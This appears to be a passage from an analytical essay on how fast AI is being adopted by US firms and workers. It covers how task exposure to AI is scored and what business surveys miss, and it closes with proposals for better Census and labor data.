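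The 0.4-point dip in the first survey that asked about "Super Intelligence" could easily have produced a second episode of this kind. There were good reasons to ignore the dip, since it was smaller than the margin of error, coincided with a new wording, and came from a single reading. Willison's updated chart handles changes in wording well by averaging the surveys separately for each wording and leaving a gap until six readings exist. The first average under the newest wording therefore won't be available until January 2027.

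### Capability, revenue and the share of firms

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of the leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). Over roughly the same year, the share of American firms using AI rose by about 7 percentage points.

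| Measure | Change | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of leading models | Doubles every 3.6 months | about 10 |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | 12 |
| Share of US firms using AI | 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 1.5 |
| Odds that a US firm uses AI | 0.21 to 0.33 in 46 weeks | 1.7 |

Part of the contrast comes from the units, because a share that starts at 17 percent can't grow twelvefold without passing 100 percent. But the corresponding odds, which have no upper limit, grew by a factor of only 1.7.

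If the number of Anthropic's customers had grown only as fast as the share of firms using AI, its revenue growth would mean that each customer now spends about eight times as much as a year ago. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic also took customers from other providers. The St. Louis Fed reports, using Ramp's data, that Anthropic gained ground so quickly in early 2026 that it became the most widely paid-for provider, while OpenAI's share leveled off. Anthropic's revenue growth therefore overstates the growth in AI spending as a whole. Its revenue also includes customers abroad, and its growth is slowing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose about 47 percent over the previous quarter, after rising about 144 percent the quarter before. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still mean nearly a fivefold rise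 in a year.

A yes-or-no adoption rate doesn't measure growth in spending by firms that already use AI. Imagine 100 firms, of which 24 spend $100 a month on AI and a software company spends $50,000. If the software company increases its spending tenfold, total spending goes from $52,400 to $502,400 a month, but the adoption rate stays at 25 percent. If instead 25 more firms start spending $100 a month, the adoption rate doubles and total spending rises by about 5 percent.

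Worker surveys suggest that growth in spending comes from a minority of heavy users. In November 2025, according to Allen, 12 percent of American workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, up from about 9 percent a year earlier. The share who used it at all rose from 31 to 41 percent. Daily users were 29 percent of all users in both years, so the typical user wasn't turning to AI more often. But daily users include both people who ask a chatbot one question each morning and programmers who run AI agents all day. Among consumers, the research institute Epoch AI found that the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025.

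METR's tasks are also narrower than the work done across the economy. Most involve software, where a test can show whether the work is right. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify, because developers can train models most easily where they can check the answer. A tenfold increase in the time horizon on programming tasks may change little for a company that manages apartment buildings.

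The share of firms using AI may also be an imprecise measure for linking AI use to economic results. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found that output since 2020 grew more in the combinations of state and industry where more workers reported using AI. They did not find the same pattern with the BTOS firm rates, but they had those only by industry, which gave them far fewer data points. The weaker result may therefore reflect coarse data as much as the difference between asking firms and asking workers. They call both results descriptive, not causal.

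### Whether slow diffusion delays the effects

Many economists expect AI to follow the path of earlier technologies, whose effects came long after their invention. Goldschlag gives several examples. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78 percent of capacity. The first industrial robot entered use in 1961, and 60 years later 12 percent of American manufacturing plants used robots. The table shows yearly growth in odds for two of his other examples, alongside the AI figures.

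| Technology | Change | Odds multiplied by, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, share of manufacturing horsepower | 9% to 53%, 1909–1929 | 1.13 |
| Computers at work, share of employed adults | 24.6% to 49.8%, 1984–1997 | 1.09 |
| Generative AI at work, share of workers | 31.0% to 40.7%, 2024–2025 | 1.5 |
| AI in any business function, share of firms | 17.3% to 24.6%, 2025–2026 | 1.7 |

AI is spreading several times faster than electricity or office computers did, perhaps partly because a subscription is easier to install than an electric motor. Computers took 13 years to go from a quarter of workers to half. If AI adoption follows the curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would go from a quarter of firms to half in a little over two years, by the end of 2028. Goldschlag notes that social media spread about as quickly, from 5 percent of adults to over 40 percent in five years.

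The case for a long delay therefore has to rest on what adopters must do next, as well as how many there are. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas argues that bottleneck tasks, the steps in a job that AI can't yet speed up, will delay gains in national data. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a partner still needs a day to approve it, the client waits a day. Imas thinks firms may now be in the dip of the productivity J-curve, but that reorganization, training and better tools should produce gains before too long.

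Economists disagree about whether the dip is over. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the "harvest phase" of the curve had started. A day earlier, Ma (2026) had reported Slok's less certain view that AI might or might not follow a J-curve. Estimates of the gain also differ. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast a productivity gain of about 0.5 percent over ten years, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis measured 1.9 percent of extra productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Acemoglu's forecast is already out of date if AI caused most of that extra growth, but nobody has shown that it did.

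The opposing argument is that AI use at a few firms can matter before most firms adopt it. This argument is strongest for companies that develop AI. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict that if AI agents automate AI research, many years of progress at the current rate could happen in months. This would require heavy use at perhaps ten companies. Ten firms out of 5.8 million would add 0.0002 percentage points to the BTOS adoption rate, and since the Bureau samples about one business in five, it would probably invite only two of them.

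Heavy AI use in a single industry can also raise national output. If AI raised output by 1 percent at firms that produce half of GDP, GDP would rise by 0.5 percent. If it doubled the output of an industry that produces 2 percent of GDP, GDP would rise by 2 percent, at least at first. Bottlenecks weaken this argument too. When software becomes cheap and plentiful, for example, each extra program is worth less, and the rest of the economy limits how much software anyone can use.

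The past year's figures give some support to the slow view, at least for the economy as a whole. Models' time horizons grew about tenfold while the odds that a firm uses AI grew by a factor of 1.7, so adoption evidently doesn't grow in proportion to model capability. Growth in the odds rose from 7 to 16 percent per 12 weeks during 2026, which could be a delayed response to better models. If it is, and if heavy users' automated research makes models improve even faster, other firms will adopt AI sooner, and forecasts based on last year's adoption rates will be too low.

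## What adoption data say about who is exposed to AI

A claim that some share of people is "exposed" to AI can mean three things. Task exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Workplace exposure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Public exposure is the share of customers and citizens whom an organization's AI affects, for instance by ranking their job applications or deciding on their loans. Adoption surveys measure workplace exposure when their results are weighted by employment. They also help check estimates of task exposure, but they contain almost no information about public exposure.

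### How researchers score task exposure

Most estimates of task exposure start from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and abilities involved in around 800 occupations. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a widely used set of scores in 2021, based on abilities. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and asked people recruited online how closely each one relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity. Adding up the answers gives each ability a score. An occupation's score is then an average over its abilities:

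occupation score = sum of (ability score × importance × level required) ÷ sum of (importance × level required)

The result has no natural unit, so it can rank accountants above roofers but can't show what share of an accountant's work AI could do.

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock scored tasks instead. According to Anthropic, which uses their scores in a labor market study, a task gets 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that speedup would also require extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, averages 0.6.

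Researchers calculate an industry's exposure score by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by each occupation's share of the industry's jobs. Goldschlag notes that Felten and colleagues took those shares from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers.

| Occupation | Score | Share of a building contractor's staff | Share of an insurance broker's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site workers | 0.1 | 75% | 0% |
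| Managers and sales staff | 0.5 | 15% | 60% |
| Office clerks | 0.9 | 10% | 40% |
| Industry score | | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The two approaches produce similar rankings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a 2026 paper on working conditions, finds a correlation of 0.83 across occupations between a score for language models and the Felten score. That agreement doesn't show that either score is correct. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement. It cites work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico showing that scores from language models change substantially depending on which model does the rating. Scores also become outdated. Eloundou and colleagues rated what models could do in early 2023, so the tasks they scored zero probably include many that today's models can speed up.

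### Exposure scores and reported use

Exposure scores and business surveys broadly agree about sectors. Information, professional services and finance rank high on both, and construction, hotels and restaurants rank low. This agreement supports the scores less than it seems to, because sectors ranked in a similar order before chatbots. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.89 between sectors' AI use in the 2018 ABS and in the BTOS in 2025-26. The 2018 rates also correlate at 0.92 with sectors' use of cloud computing. Any score that ranked office work above manual work would match the BTOS fairly well, even if it contained no information about AI.

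The clearest cases of high exposure and low use are within sectors. Finance is among the most exposed, yet only 36 percent of its firms told the Census Bureau in June 2026 that they used AI. Construction has a low average exposure score, but almost any contractor with an office produces estimates, invoices and letters, and Anthropic estimates that language models could speed up 90 percent of office and administrative tasks. Fewer than one in ten construction firms reported using AI the previous winter.

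Subtracting a share of firms from a share of tasks gives a meaningless number. Anthropic avoids this by estimating both what AI could do and what people use it for as shares of tasks. Its "observed exposure" measure counts a task as covered if people use Claude, the company's AI model, for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. In computer and mathematical jobs, models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, and observed exposure is 33 percent.

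That gap overstates how much potential is unused. Because the measure gives half weight to tasks that Claude only assists with, it would reach only about 50 percent if Claude assisted people with every feasible task but never worked alone. The measure also excludes work that people do with other companies' models. Some potential is still unused, however. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. The company suggests that the reasons for such cases include legal limits, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result.

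Across 756 occupations, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou score and Anthropic's observed exposure. The score therefore accounts for about 41 percent (0.64 squared) of the variation in observed exposure. Some of this correlation is built in, because Anthropic counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible.

Surveys of workers give a cleaner test of whether exposure predicts use. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, compared exposure scores with German employees' reported AI use and found that a model based on exposure alone explained 14 percent of the variation in use across occupations. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that exposure strongly predicts use, based on interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that the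 share of workers in Britain using AI software rose from 18 to 25 percent between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, with the increase confined to the more exposed jobs.

These results are compatible. Explaining 14 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. At that strength, highly exposed occupations will use AI much more on average, but many individual occupations will use it far more or less than their scores predict.

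Lindenlaub and colleagues argue that exposure scores leave out whether AI saves money. An employer gains from using AI on a task only if AI is cheaper than the worker, which depends on the worker's pay and speed as well as the technology. Suppose a report costs $8 to produce with AI, including the time needed to check it. An analyst who earns $60 an hour and writes six reports an hour costs $10 per report, so AI saves money. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and writes four costs $5, so it doesn't. The two tasks could have the same exposure score. An index that adds these costs accounts for almost 60 percent of the variation in AI use. But Lindenlaub and colleagues inferred the cost of using AI on each task from where workers had adopted it, so some of the improved fit comes from using adoption to predict adoption. A test on another country or a later year would be more convincing.

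Henseke finds that the link between exposure and use is stronger for workers who have university degrees, do abstract work, or have a say in decisions at work. Workplace size made no difference. Women used AI less than men, and the gap was mainly in the most exposed occupations.

Most research on AI and jobs treats exposure as a stand-in for use, which can make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose half the workers in highly exposed occupations use AI, a quarter of those in other occupations do, and AI cuts employment by 8 percent wherever workers use it. Employment falls by 4 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second. A researcher who compares the groups will find a difference of 2 percentage points, a quarter of the 8 percent effect among users, and could easily miss it in a small sample.

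*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from what firms actually do. It searches résumés for the employees who build AI systems at each firm, extracts what those systems do, and matches that to the tasks of the firm's other workers. Its measure of adoption closely tracks the BTOS, but it ends in 2023 and misses firms that buy their AI from someone else. Small businesses now usually start by buying AI, so the method would work poorly for today's small adopters.

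### Workers whose employers use AI

*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of workplace exposure to AI before chatbots. It uses the 2019 ABS, which covered 2016 to 2018, and finds that the 3.2 percent of firms that used AI employed 12.6 percent of workers.

AI use was low even among firms that were large for their industry. Among the top 1 percent of firms in each industry by employment, 5.5 percent used AI, compared with 3.1 percent of firms just above the median. The 12.6 percent figure is more than double the top group's rate, so the very largest firms in that group must have used AI much more than the rest of it, or AI must have been most common in industries with giant firms.

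Acemoglu and colleagues attribute larger firms' higher use of AI to fixed costs. A firm pays once to adapt AI to a task and then saves a little each time it performs the task. If adapting it costs $100,000 and each use saves $2, the firm breaks even after 50,000 uses, which a large firm reaches much sooner. This explanation applies better to custom-built systems than to chatbot subscriptions, which have almost no fixed cost.

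Firms' most common reason for adopting the five technologies in the survey (AI, robotics, specialized software, dedicated equipment and cloud computing) was to improve the quality or reliability of their processes. Weighted by employment, just over half of the AI users said they wanted to automate tasks that workers had been doing. These firms employed 6.8 percent of American workers. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against reading such figures as the share of workers at risk, because a firm can automate one department without automating the others.

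The study doesn't show that AI adopters were already more productive before they adopted, though accounts of it sometimes say so. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the 11.4 percent productivity advantage in 2018, at the end of the period, and it applies to firms that used any of the five technologies. AI alone was associated with about 2 percent higher productivity, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It rises to about 4 percent if the regression leaves out cloud computing, which 86 percent of the AI users also had.

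Firms that adopted AI tended to be larger, faster-growing and better-paying beforehand. Firms that paid higher wages in 2015 were slightly more likely to use AI in the next three years. In a follow-up, *Advanced Technology Adoption*, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2023) traced the workplaces of adopting firms back to 1978. Workplaces whose firms later used AI or robots were already larger and growing faster than others decades before the technologies spread. Their lead in growth didn't widen as use became more common, and for robot users it narrowed from 0.8 percent a year before 1999 to 0.4 percent afterward. So when an AI-using firm grows faster than its rivals today, the most likely explanation is that it was already doing so before it adopted AI.

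The share of workers whose employer uses AI has risen a great deal since 2018. In the winter of 2025-26 the BTOS figure was 32 percent, two and a half times the 2019 ABS figure, although the BTOS question was broader and covered a much shorter period. The BTOS misses a lot of use, so a more realistic range for late 2025 is 41 to 78 percent. If the odds that a worker's employer uses AI have since grown by a factor of about 1.5, in line with the growth in workers' own use, the range for late 2026 is roughly 51 to 84 percent.

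The figure counts everyone at a firm that uses AI anywhere, so at those levels it no longer separates workers AI affects from those it doesn't.

### Customers and citizens

A large share of the public can be exposed to AI even when few firms use it. In a hypothetical market of 100 lenders, 95 small ones have 1,000 customers each and five large ones have a million each. If three of the large lenders use AI to decide on loans and nobody else does, the adoption rate is 3 percent, but 59 percent of customers borrow from a lender that uses it. If 20 of the small lenders use AI instead, the adoption rate is 20 percent, but those lenders have only 0.4 percent of customers.

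People also deal with many organizations. If someone deals with ten firms in a month, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of using AI on its customers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The chances aren't independent, since a person whose bank uses AI probably has an insurer that does too, but the share of people affected will still be well above the share for any one market.

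Adoption data don't prove that public exposure to AI is high. A bank that uses AI only to summarize internal memos counts as an adopter, though its customers may never notice. The surveys can't distinguish that bank from one that uses AI to refuse loans. Jarmin lists three Census Bureau business surveys with AI questions: the ABS, the BTOS and a survey of management practices in factories. The table shows what the AI questions in these surveys and Eurostat's cover.

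| Missing information | Closest question that agencies ask now |
|---|---|
| Whether AI acts without a person reviewing the result | Whether AI augmented or replaced employees' tasks |
| Which decisions about people AI makes or shapes | Which business functions use AI |
| How many customers, applicants or patients AI affects | How many employees the firm has |
| Which company supplies the AI | Whether the firm builds, buys or sells AI |

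The right column is no substitute for the left. A firm that uses AI in human resources gives the same BTOS answer whether the AI writes job advertisements or rejects applicants. The supplier matters because a fault in one widely used model would affect the customers of every firm that relies on it. The ABS covers the supply of AI to some extent. In the 2019 round, 0.5 percent of firms sold AI or products that contained it, and Hampole and colleagues cite ABS data in which 49 percent of intensive AI users did their own AI research and development. But these answers don't show how many adopters depend on the same system.

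The BTOS leaves out public bodies, so it doesn't capture citizens' exposure to AI used by government. A welfare office that used AI to flag suspicious claims, for example, wouldn't be counted in the adoption rate.

Employment weighting comes closest to a customer-weighted rate, but it is a poor substitute, because an online platform with 2,000 staff may have more users than a supermarket chain with 200,000. Weighting firms by sales would be better, and the Bureau could probably do it without asking anything new, since it already uses receipts to decide which businesses belong in the survey. Sales weights would also distort the rate, though, because a fuel wholesaler has huge sales and few customers.

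### Proposals for better data

Goldschlag's June 2026 essay for EIG makes eleven recommendations, most of them about workers and about firms' demand for labor. Goldschlag recommends that the Census Bureau include AI questions in the ABS every year and run the BTOS supplement regularly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would use its monthly survey of job openings to ask employers how many hires and departures AI had caused, and the Current Population Survey would also include AI questions. The Census Bureau has already started asking workers about AI on a smaller scale, with questions in a household survey in March, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026).

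The more ambitious recommendations involve linking existing records. States collect employers' quarterly payroll reports to run unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau combines them into a national database of who works where, which it uses to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Bureau could match each firm that answered the BTOS or ABS to its payroll records, then compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI with those at similar firms that don't, so nobody would have to guess what headcount would have been without AI. Because adopters were already growing faster, the comparison would have to account for earlier growth, and the payroll records go back far enough to do that.

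Most payroll reports don't list workers' occupations, so the linked data couldn't show whether a firm had cut programmers or drivers. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from income tax returns, or having more states follow Washington, which requires employers to report them. Researchers could then compare exposure scores with what happens to particular jobs at firms known to use AI.

The third source is the AI companies. Under a data-sharing agreement, a company could give the Bureau a list of its business customers to match to the Bureau's register, as the Bureau already does with patent owners. That would identify each firm's supplier and might measure how heavily the firm uses AI, filling two of the largest gaps. Goldschlag also wants the companies to adopt a common method for turning usage logs into statistics about tasks. Each company now analyzes its users in its own way, and no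 company's users are representative.

The spending question planned for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey is the closest to happening. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* notes that the US national accounts have no line for AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) urged the Census Bureau to cover AI investment. Dollar figures would measure intensity and show how concentrated spending is. But they would arrive late and miss free tools, AI inside ordinary software and, depending on the wording, the salaries of engineers who build a firm's own systems.

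Cost is mainly an objection to the linked data. Adding a question to an existing form is cheap, but extracting occupations from millions of tax returns takes staff, legal approvals and years of checking. Goldschlag concedes that getting the states to standardize their records would be difficult.

Adding one minute to the BTOS would take firms little time, less than 9,000 hours a year nationwide at about 20,000 replies every two weeks. The greater risk is that a longer form would lower the response rate of a voluntary survey that only about 10 percent of the sample answers. Detailed questions therefore fit better in the ABS, which firms are required to answer. Asking employers to count the layoffs that AI caused has a different problem, since many won't know and those that do may not want to report it.

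Privacy is the hardest objection. Linked files would combine tax, payroll and commercial records, and Goldschlag accepts that some of the proposals require lifting legal barriers to sharing data. The AI companies' logs contain the text of people's conversations, though an agency would need only customer names, amounts and totals by type of task. Firms might still object to the government knowing how much AI they buy, and an AI company has commercial reasons to keep its customer list private. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also banned adding random noise to published data. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators have long relied on such noise to protect employers, so the Bureau may have to publish less detail just as researchers ask for more.

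Even if agencies adopted all eleven recommendations, nobody would know how many people are subject to decisions that AI makes without review. AI companies can't work this out from their records, because they may not know whether a customer's request concerns one loan applicant or a template for a million letters. Agencies would have to ask the firms that use AI. The ABS would be a good survey for these questions, because firms must respond and its 2019 sample included every firm with more than 500 employees. The United States has only about 20,000 firms of that size, so ten minutes of questions for each would take about 3,300 hours in total.

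The answers would be imperfect. Respondents at large employers often couldn't tell the Census Bureau whether AI had taken over any of their workers' tasks, and they might know even less about which of their systems act without review. A company could also worry about creating a written record of automated decisions, although the law keeps its answers confidential. But a high rate of "do not know" answers from the country's biggest employers would still be worth publishing.
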